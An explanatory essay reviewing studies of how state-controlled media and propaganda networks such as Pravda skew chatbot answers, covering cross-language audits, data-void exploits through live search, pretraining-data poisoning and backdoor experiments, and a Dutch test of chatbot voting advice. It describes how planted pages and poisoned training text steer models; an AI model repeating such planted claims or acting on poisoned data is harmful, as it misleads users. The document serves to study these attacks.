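The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000, and gave each copy the same post-training, mostly in English. Then they asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with the answer from a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training, and picked the one more favourable to China.

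After further training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The 80% figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers became, but the example below suggests that the change could be large.

| Extra training text (64,000 examples) | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
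|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Random web text | Yes, an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy" |

All three collections (scripted news, unscripted news and random web text) made the model more favourable to the government, so part of the effect comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. When asked whether local elections are fair, the model trained on random web text answered that China had a multi-party system. This was more favourable than the answer from the model trained on unscripted news, which mentioned that candidates need the government's approval. Across all the questions, though, scripted news had the strongest effect.

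The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the best evidence that the government's own wording matters, since both collections come from newspapers and cover similar subjects. The match was loose, with categories as broad as "business and finance", so differences in content may explain some of the gap. But the unscripted articles also came from state-controlled papers, so the comparison leaves out whatever slant the two collections share and probably understates the overall effect of state control.

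A referee for *Nature* objected that the experiment was unrealistic because commercial models are trained on a huge mixture of text that includes little propaganda, while this fairly small model was trained on almost nothing else. Waight and colleagues replied that official text makes up more than a small part of Chinese documents about leaders, and that post-training came after the propaganda, as it would in a commercial model. But they agreed that the experiment could only be suggestive. They also note that models retain recent text better, which would inflate the effect.

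Another of their checks suggests that the effect is smaller in commercial assistants. The scripted news made less difference when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, and commercial assistants presumably get plenty of post-training in Chinese. The main result still held in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

### The same question in Chinese and English

Outside researchers cannot retrain commercial models such as GPT-4o without Chinese state media in the training data, so Waight and colleagues used the same model's English answers as a baseline for its Chinese ones. In the Llama experiment, scripted news had changed answers to Chinese questions more than answers to English ones. If commercial models learned from similar text, they too should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

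The logic is easier to assess in symbols. Let s be the effect of state-controlled text on how favourable an answer is, and t the effect of everything else that differs between languages, such as politeness or the opinions of ordinary writers. The gap between the two answers is then

(s_Chinese − s_English) + (t_Chinese − t_English).

The gap equals the full effect of state media on Chinese answers only if s_English is zero and the two t terms are equal. State text also affects English answers somewhat, which makes the gap too small. A difference between the t terms could make the gap too large or too small, and most objections to the study are about this difference.

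In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers. The researchers had translated both answers into the same language, so the assistants couldn't tell which was originally in Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants chose the originally Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries and their leaders, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

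Language models then judged a larger set of questions. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 68.8% of pairs for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The larger of each company's two models had the higher percentage. GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Anthropic ones, so each judge rated some of its own answers. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers had three people label a sample of the pairs and used a statistical method to correct for the judges' errors. The estimates hardly changed.

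Models were not consistently more favourable to the governments of the United States or the United Kingdom in Chinese, which counts against the alternative explanation that they simply write more politely about politics in that language. But several models were clearly more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, and the judges chose the Chinese answer in 54% to 78% of pairs. Waight and colleagues treat this as spillover from text about China, though it could also reflect what Chinese media, or ordinary Chinese writers, say about those two countries.

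A comparison with the United States can't rule out patriotism as the cause, since people may write more favorably about their own country in any language. It also can't show which language's text is less accurate. English-language news about China may be unfairly harsh, which would produce the same gap.

Comparing a model's answers in the two Chinese scripts might separate the effect of language from that of government. People in mainland China write in simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones and have had much freer media for most of the web's history. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) put 1,200 questions to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, using both scripts and English. A difference between the scripts would be hard to attribute to Chinese manners. Finding no difference would not rule out an effect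 of state media, because the scripts share many characters, and in the Llama experiment the effect of simplified-character news carried over strongly to traditional Chinese.

### What people really ask

The questions in the fourth study were blunt, such as whether a named leader is a dictator. For the fifth study, Waight and colleagues used questions that people had really asked and that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

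The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, users asked the model to write something in 46, often for school or work, and asked for information or an opinion in only 29. A slant may therefore reach more readers through essays and work documents than through direct answers, and those readers may not know that a chatbot was involved.

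The gap between languages is also small compared with the gap between developers. In *Fortune*, Osmonbekov (2026) contrasts the research with a year of warnings about Chinese models that have Beijing's censorship built in. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o on the same questions, and DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China 99% of the time, in English as well as Chinese. A developer under a government's authority can shape a model through its training data and post-training. Scraped text alone seems to have a weaker effect, but it reaches models that the government has no authority over.

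### Text that censors remove

The matching in the first study can detect only text that exists. Censors also delete text, which can change a corpus more than adding the same amount. Suppose people write 1,000 documents about a leader, half of them favourable and half critical. If the government publishes 400 scripted articles praising the leader, 64% of the documents will be favourable. If it deletes 400 of the critical ones instead, the share rises to 83%. It would have to publish 2,000 articles to reach that share without deleting anything.

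The Llama experiment used random Chinese web text as a neutral comparison, but mainland censors had already removed some criticism from it, and writers who feared punishment had left out more. The text's effect on the model may therefore be partly an effect of state control. It may also reflect sincere opinion, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Yang and Roberts, who also worked on the *Nature* paper, had studied censorship more directly in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They trained word embeddings on Baidu Baike, a Chinese-language encyclopaedia that operates under Chinese censorship, and on Chinese Wikipedia, which the government blocks. The two sets of embeddings associated concepts such as democracy and freedom with different adjectives.

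That comparison holds the language and type of text roughly constant, unlike a comparison of Chinese with English. But the encyclopaedias also have different writers, since Wikipedia's Chinese editors include many people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere abroad, so some of the difference would probably remain without censorship.

### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, the gap should also appear in other countries with controlled media, and not in countries with a free press. The sixth study therefore covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. This excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic, in which no single government dominates the text. Four models answered 4,941 questions about the countries' institutions, leaders and political systems, once in the local language and once in English.

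The less free a country's press was, the more often models gave the more favourable answer in the local language. In the countries with the freest press, the models showed little difference between languages or tended to be more critical in the local one. This is the best reply to the objection that people everywhere write more warmly about their own country, because Danish and Finnish answers should then have been more favourable too.

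Waight and colleagues also asked models about the United States and China in each local language. Answers about the United States did not follow the same pattern, so the result isn't due to a generally more favorable tone in some languages. But answers about China were somewhat more favorable in the languages of countries with little press freedom. The results were similar when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, so a peculiarity of English-language news is a less likely cause. They were also similar with Chinese as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet. Other measures of media freedom gave much the same pattern.

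The result is still a correlation across 37 countries, and press freedom is correlated with many other things. The six countries in the top press-freedom category are all Nordic or Baltic (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden). The six in the bottom category are India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. The two groups also differ in wealth, region and how much text they have online. The published checks vary the measure of press freedom, the comparison language and the judge, but don't adjust for any of these differences.

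The main index of press freedom, from Reporters Without Borders, also covers journalists' safety and finances. A country can score badly because reporting there is dangerous, even if its government scripts very little news. The additional measures, which include censorship and the extent to which the media can deliver a single political doctrine, are closer to the state control that the theory is about.

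Questions about leaders showed much smaller differences between countries than questions about institutions did. Waight and colleagues suggest this is because models, especially Claude, avoid judging politicians. The researchers' choice of leaders may also have contributed. For most countries, they asked about two leaders in power and two from the opposition, and a favorable answer about an opposition leader isn't a sign of government influence.

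### Do newer models do the same?

Waight and colleagues' paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the companies had essentially retired the models in it by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore reran their analyses on the latest models, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The results are on their website.

*Model Audit* reports that every commercial model tested was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Cross-National Audit* likewise finds more favourable answers in the local languages of countries with less press freedom.

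These reruns show that the gap wasn't limited to models from 2024. However, the same team ran them with largely the same questions, so they can't reveal a flaw in those questions. The judging has improved, since models no longer mark only their own developer's answers. *Cross-Model Audit* ranks nine models against one another, with DeepSeek V3.2 and an open model from OpenAI as judges. The site leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, so if a model refuses the most sensitive ones, its score describes only its answers to the milder ones.

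The referee who doubted the Llama experiment also thought the main finding unsurprising, and pointed to earlier studies that had found differences between languages. Zhou and Zhang, for example, reported in *Political biases and inconsistencies in bilingual GPT models* (2024) that GPT's answers in English and Chinese were less consistent on Chinese politics than on American politics. Waight and colleagues accept that their fourth study agrees with this work. They add evidence that official wording is in the corpora, that commercial models have memorised some of it, and that training on it moves a model in the expected direction. They acknowledge that none of their studies alone proves that state media caused the gap in ChatGPT or Claude. They argue that this explanation best fits all six studies, but the size of state media's contribution remains unknown.

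Chatbots that search the web can also pick up state media while answering a question. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of how models answer questions about Iran in Persian, classifies each website the models cite by who runs and funds it. The categories include the Iranian state, agencies linked to the Revolutionary Guards, foreign governments and independent outlets. The audit left 7.3% of the citations unclassified, most of which led to anonymous, recently registered Persian sites. Readers can at least see where a claim came from when a model cites a page, which is usually not possible when the model learned the claim in training.

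### Which institutions can have this effect?

Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest under three conditions. First, it produces a large share of the text on some subject. Second, it repeats its main ideas in consistent wording, which makes them easier for a model to learn. Third, it writes in a language that is scarce in training corpora and used mostly in one country, so little outside text competes with its own. The Chinese government meets these conditions fairly well when it writes about its own leaders. The British government doesn't, because people all over the world write about it in English.

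The conditions can hold without censorship or bad intentions, so the researchers also tested them on childhood vaccination. Health ministries publish most of the official text about their vaccine schedules, repeat it in nearly the same form and write it in the national language. The researchers collected 1,128 recommended ages from 59 countries, each for one dose of one vaccine. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus how many months old a child should be for each dose, using the country's main language but not naming the country.

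For the 487 doses where the local recommendation differed from the American one, models were more likely to give the local answer if a larger share of the language's speakers lived in the country in question. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance of a correct local answer was 8% in a country with 60% of the speakers and 17% in one with 98%. This supports the third condition, and patriotism or a kinder tone can hardly explain the answers on this subject.

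But it also shows that a national institution can have little influence on what models say. Where the local and American schedules differed, the models still gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time. GPT-4o was far more likely to give parents American advice than their own health ministry's, even when they asked in a language spoken almost entirely in one country.

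## Can propaganda networks plant claims in chatbots on purpose?

Some propagandists try to influence chatbots on purpose, though state-controlled media can also influence them without anyone planning it. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He is at least partly right, since researchers have published a single web page on an obscure subject and then found chatbots citing it. There is much less evidence that a planted claim can get into a chatbot's answers through its training data.

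A claim learned in training takes months to reach users, but it can stay in the model for as long as people use it. A claim found through live search reaches users much sooner, but only while the search engine keeps returning the page.

On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused a US Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct. By 2 November, AI tools from Google and Microsoft had repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. That is too soon for the claims to have come from training data, so the tools almost certainly found them through live search.

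Press coverage often confuses the two routes. Meduza titled its 2025 article *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, but the report it describes, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data".

### The Pravda network

That report, by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, made the Pravda network famous. The network's pro-Kremlin websites copy all their posts in bulk from Russian state media, official websites and Telegram channels. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea that the EU sanctioned in July 2025.

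The sanctions did not stop the Pravda network. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts just over 15 million articles from June 2023 to October 2026, on 88 websites in 47 languages, with about 18,000 new ones a day. Its yearly totals leave only about 3 million articles before 2025. Most press reports give 3.6 million for 2024 alone, which may be too high, although CheckFirst also removed possible duplicates, which may explain some of the difference.

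Several groups that track the network think it targets chatbots more than human readers, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". They infer this from how the network behaves. Dougan's speech supports the inference, but NewsGuard presents the speech as foreshadowing the strategy, not as a statement by the people who run the sites. Propagandists also have reasons to boast, since their budgets may depend on seeming influential.

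Links to the network have spread to sites that people trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to it on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, nearly four fifths of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions.

### 33% or 5%?

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. NewsGuard normally uses three prompts per claim, which would make 450 answers, and the percentages fit that total.

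A few months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used the site to support a false claim.

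The wording of the prompts explains some of the gap. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, each set of three prompts includes a neutral question about a claim, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt from a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and did not publish the full set. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that such prompts are "a feature, not a bug", because some users want their beliefs confirmed and others want to mass-produce falsehoods.

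That is a fair defence of the prompts as a test of safeguards, but they are a poor test of whether networks have planted claims in chatbots. If a user supplies a false claim and asks for an article about it, a compliant chatbot will write one whether or not any network has published the claim.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, measured how the wording of a question affects the sources chatbots cite. Four chatbots answered questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. They cited sources tied to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. An auditor could therefore more than double the rate by rewording the questions, without changing the chatbots or the topics. Only two of the links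 led to the Pravda network.

The scoring method also affects the results. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim with at most a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also accuse NewsGuard of combining claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. That accusation looks too strong because the published breakdown lists debunked claims separately, but answers with weak warnings could still account for much of the 33.5%.

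Different prompts can explain only part of the gap. Five of the 13 prompts that Alyukov and colleagues used came from NewsGuard's report, and those five produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 supportive answers were among them, the rate for those prompts would be 13%, still below NewsGuard's. The rest of the gap must come from the scoring, the choice of chatbots, or changes to the chatbots between the two tests. NewsGuard's ten chatbots included smaller products such as You.com's assistant, which Alyukov and colleagues left out.

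Neither audit compared the network's claims with similar false claims that nobody had tried to spread to chatbots. NewsGuard's other audits allow a rough comparison. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims from the news in general 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The 33% for Pravda's claims falls within that range, so it doesn't show that flooding the web gave them any advantage.

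NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells its own AI answer service and promotes it by describing the leading models as "highly unreliable". This is a reason to want its full prompts and answers published, but it doesn't make the figures wrong.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots cite Pravda mainly because of data voids, which are topics with little reliable text online. If someone asks about a supposed laboratory in a small Armenian town and only pro-Kremlin sites mention it, a search will return those sites and the chatbot will have no better source to use.

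Their main evidence is that all 34 citations came from ten narrow prompts and none from three prompts about well-known falsehoods. In their statistical test, prompts that closely matched Pravda stories were more likely to produce citations. However, the answers were not independent, because Copilot received each prompt eight times and answered almost identically each time. Its citations could therefore have come from as few as five prompts. If they did, and the type of prompt made no difference, all five would still be narrow ones about one time in five.

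Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, constructed 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's text or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers. When a chatbot used or cited the content, it added a warning only 26.8% of the time. Because the researchers controlled the pages, this is direct evidence that planting can work through live search. But an answer that mentions a page doesn't necessarily endorse it, and the test covered only users who already had a reason to ask about the subject.

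The experiment also gives reason to doubt that "grooming" and "data voids" are competing explanations. A data void makes it easier to plant claims, and someone may fill it deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that Pravda works this way, because it translates everything its sources publish, whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a network that publishes 18,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them, and the lack of intent doesn't make the answers any better for users.

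Data voids do not explain every citation of Russian sources. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examines 18,263 answers collected from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. They appeared most often on well-documented topics, whereas data voids would make them most common on poorly documented ones.

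Pravda accounted for 1% of those citations. Most led to openly Russian state media and institutions, and their share didn't rise as the vote approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, who work at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources, not to a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. For Russian speakers in Latvia, open state media therefore seems to matter far more than Pravda, a network built to look independent.

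### Why the 2026 audits disagree

Later audits have produced an even wider range of results. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. It published the results as *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

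The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran.

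The largest audit is Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). Their automated system wrote 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on ordinary news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from Pravda | Repeats the claim, even with a mild warning | 33.5% |
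| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, mostly obscure | Confirms the claim | 5% |
| GDI | Claims that mainstream media barely cover | Repeats the claim, even if the answer disputes it | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from one Russian organisation | Supports or amplifies the claim | About 17% |
| NPR | False narratives from three states | Fails to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |
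| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda narratives about Ukraine | Agrees with the narrative | Under 10% |

GDI's high figures include answers that repeated a claim without presenting it as true. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Mistral was also inconsistent when GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It sometimes answered that Russia had, and at least once that it had found no evidence of this.

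The Demos results depend just as heavily on scoring. About 17% of answers supported or amplified the claims, and only 52% rebutted them directly. Most of the others used the organisation's narratives without mentioning their source. One could reasonably report a failure rate of 17% or 48%, depending on whether these other answers count as failures.

Greene and Shapiro blame the alarming results of earlier audits mainly on their small scale, but the choice of questions seems to matter more than their number. A small sample makes an estimate less precise, not consistently too high. If GDI asked 6,000 questions about claims that hardly anyone else has covered, it would probably still get a figure near 70%. Greene and Shapiro's way of choosing questions is clearly better, because they sample them systematically. In their results, agreement with propaganda was even rarer for ordinary questions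 about Ukraine.

Their study used the same automated system to produce the questions and measure the answers, so a consistent scoring mistake would affect all 90,000. It doesn't rank the chatbots overall, but it found that Gemini cited no Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

Audits can't measure how often real users get propaganda unless auditors know what users ask. Suppose 1% of questions about the war concern claims that only pro-Kremlin sites cover, and the chatbot repeats the claim in 70% of its answers to them. If it repeats propaganda in 2% of its answers to all other questions, the overall rate is 2.7%, and both 70% and 2.7% are correct descriptions of the same chatbot. Only the companies know the real mix of questions. Google told NPR that the questions in its test were "rare" and unrepresentative, but users who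 have just seen a false story on social media are probably more likely than others to ask about it.

Comparing chatbots with other ways of searching avoids some of these problems. NPR put the same 30 questions to search engines and checked whether all the relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. For instance, all the chatbots correctly answered that Ukraine had not bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. A chatbot that repeats some planted claims can therefore still mislead its users less often than an ordinary search would.

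### Propaganda in the crawl

All these chatbots could search the web, so we can learn little about training data from the audits. To study training data, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched the Common Crawl web archive. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline*, found 37 pages from the main English Pravda site in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

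DFRLab says these pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. But each Common Crawl release has about 2 billion pages, so even if one contained all 40,000, they would make up only one page in 50,000, and developers discard most crawled pages. Dolma 3 uses crawls only up to the end of 2024, so it can contain very little of this material. The pages might still make up a large share of the text on some obscure subjects.

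To check whether models learn such text, DFRLab gave the base model of Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model's continuation matched the original almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that page at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab could not test Pravda's articles, because most of them are newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023.

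The same test detected no trace of Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to a Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or they may have been in the corpus but gone undetected, because models rarely memorise text that appears only once or twice in their training data. In a Chinese case, Common Crawl had saved several pages without any article text, because the sites loaded the text using scripts that the crawler does not run.

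These results show that propaganda can get through a large developer's filters, but that having many pages in the crawl does not guarantee that it will. The model's completion of the RT article doesn't mean that it endorses the article, just as with the memorised slogans from Chinese state media, and DFRLab did not test whether it does.

### How much would planted text change a model?

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text from outsiders could end up in a corpus through readers' comments on other people's websites. Of about 182,000 pages in a recent Common Crawl release, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers simulated the later steps, 71.9% of comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the remaining documents survived curation. The overall share is

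0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. Out of 10,000 crawled pages, 340 have comments, 244 still have them after extraction, and about 13 reach the corpus. That sounds negligible, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. It measures how much of the corpus is exposed to outsiders, not how much propaganda anyone has put there. The estimate also relies on Dolma 3's filters, and other developers' filters could give a different result.

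Graf and colleagues then trained small models on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with invented preferences, such as for Boeing over Airbus. They tested whether each model gave a higher probability to new sentences favouring the promoted company than to the same sentences with the names swapped. After pretraining, they trained the models on ordinary example dialogues that contained none of the planted text. The table shows how far the preferences of the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, moved compared with a model trained without planted text.

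| Planted share of training tokens | Base model | After training on dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

The effect on the base model is large for so little text. It barely increases between the second and third rows, so repetition beyond a certain amount adds almost nothing. The training on dialogues removed all but 2.6 points of the effect, and those may be noise, because the test had only 20 new pairs of sentences for each of three pairs of companies. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, and larger models generally kept a smaller proportion.

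DFRLab claims that once harmful content is in a model's weights, the only fix is to retrain the whole model. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strong, at least for preferences like these, since brief training not designed to correct them nearly eliminated their effect on the test. But the largest model was tiny by current standards, and a mild preference between two aircraft makers may be easier to remove than a detailed false story. The preference could also remain in a form the test didn't detect, just as post-training can make a model's answers neutral without removing a political slant.

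If each of the 40,000 Pravda pages DFRLab found had 500 tokens and all of them survived filtering, they would supply 20 million tokens, or about 0.0003% of a corpus of 6 trillion. That is a third of the smallest dose in the experiment. Pravda's pages also cover a huge range of stories, while each of Graf and colleagues' models learned one preference.

DFRLab supports its warning with an experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), who found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters, however large the rest of the corpus was. The experiment tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. The researchers did not show that 250 documents could change a model's answers about NATO or Ukraine.

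The difference matters because a trigger phrase may appear nowhere else in the corpus, in which case the 250 documents supply everything the model learns about what follows it. If another 10,000 documents contradict a planted claim about NATO, the 250 make up only 2.4% of the documents on the question. A claim about a tiny village is more like the trigger phrase, because if only 20 other documents cover the subject, the planted ones would make up 93%.

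A data void could therefore make it easier to plant claims through training as well as through live search, although none of these experiments tested false claims about obscure subjects in training data. Accurate text should have the same advantage where little else has been written. According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in training data may greatly improve models' answers about false claims.

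## How does the skew affect recommendations, such as voting advice?

A chatbot that describes fifteen political parties can give each of them a paragraph. If someone asks which one to vote for, it has to leave most out, so a small difference in how likely the model is to name each party can decide the answer. If two parties suit a voter equally well, and the model gives one a probability of 52% and the other 48%, greedy decoding would recommend the first party to every such voter.

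Most voters don't ask chatbots for voting advice, but a sizeable minority might. In a Dutch survey reported in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 thought they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Estimates of how many US adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project. The US figures are only a loose upper limit on how many have asked for voting advice, because looking up election information includes much more than asking whom to vote for.

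### The Dutch test of 2025

In October 2025, eight days before a parliamentary election, the Dutch Data Protection Authority published a test of four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. The authority gave the chatbots the opinions of invented voters, each typical of a particular party, and asked which three parties fitted best. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 voter profiles. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports 200 for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for the 15 parties.

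The authority compared the answers with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Both ask about 30 questions and use a method anyone can inspect to work out which parties are closest to the user.

According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' statement *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots ranked either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. The PVV is Geert Wilders' far-right party, and GroenLinks-PvdA is an alliance of the Greens and Labour. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) splits the total into about 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. If all 15 parties had the same number of profiles and the chatbots had matched every profile to its party, the two together would have come first in only 13% of cases.

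Four other parties, including the centre-right CDA, almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their positions. It's hard to see how a sensible formula could nearly always rank another party above the CDA for a voter who agrees with the CDA on everything. Some disagreement with the voting aids would still be reasonable, because neighbouring parties agree on many issues and the aids' results depend on their formula.

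The chatbots matched left-leaning profiles with GroenLinks-PvdA and right-leaning ones with the PVV, more or less regardless of which party the authority had based them on. The authority compared this pattern to a vacuum cleaner. Joost van der Burgt, the project's manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a single left-wing party had "sucked up all the votes" on its side, and that the same had happened on the right. The chatbots could apparently identify which side a voter was on but not which party on that side was the best match. Centrist views did badly, as one would expect if the two most recommended parties draw from opposite sides of the political spectrum.

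### What could cause the vacuum cleaner effect?

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens attributes the results to chatbots' reliance on training data that outsiders cannot check and on information from the internet that may be wrong or out of date. Van der Burgt adds that a model predicts likely words, so a well-known party on the right looks like "a safe choice", and that it may not distinguish between parties with similar programmes. The authority does not think the bias is deliberate, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don’t ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025).

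That explanation combines several causes. One is prominence, or how often people write about each party. Forecasters expected the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA to win the most seats, so there was presumably plenty of text about both. But the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although this young right-wing party had much less media coverage. They hardly named the CDA, which was close to the leaders in the polls.

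Outdated training text could explain the CDA's result. The party won only five of the 150 seats in the previous election, in 2023, so a model trained mostly on text from before its recovery would treat it as a minor party. But JA21 did even worse that year, winning one seat. Live search might have found JA21's more recent rise, but then it should have found the CDA's too. None of these causes explains the whole pattern by itself.

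The recommendation also depends on how the question is asked. During the same campaign, 47 employees of the Dutch radio station BNR asked four chatbots whom to vote for if they wanted the Netherlands to do well, and told them to name only one party. According to ioplus' *AI knows who you should vote for*, ChatGPT named D66, a socially liberal party, in three quarters of cases, whereas D66 rarely came first in the authority's test. The BNR question included no opinions to match with a party, so the answer depended on how ChatGPT interpreted "well".

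The authority's test can't separate these explanations, because it recorded which parties the chatbots named but not how often each party appears in their training text. An experimenter could give a model every party's current programme in the prompt, once with the real names and once with the names swapped. If the model still sent right-wing voters to whichever programme carried the PVV's name, the cause would be the name, whereas if it sent them to the PVV's programme under another party's name, the cause would be how the model compares positions. Running the original test with web search on and off would help isolate the effect of search.

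### A closer look at the pattern in Germany

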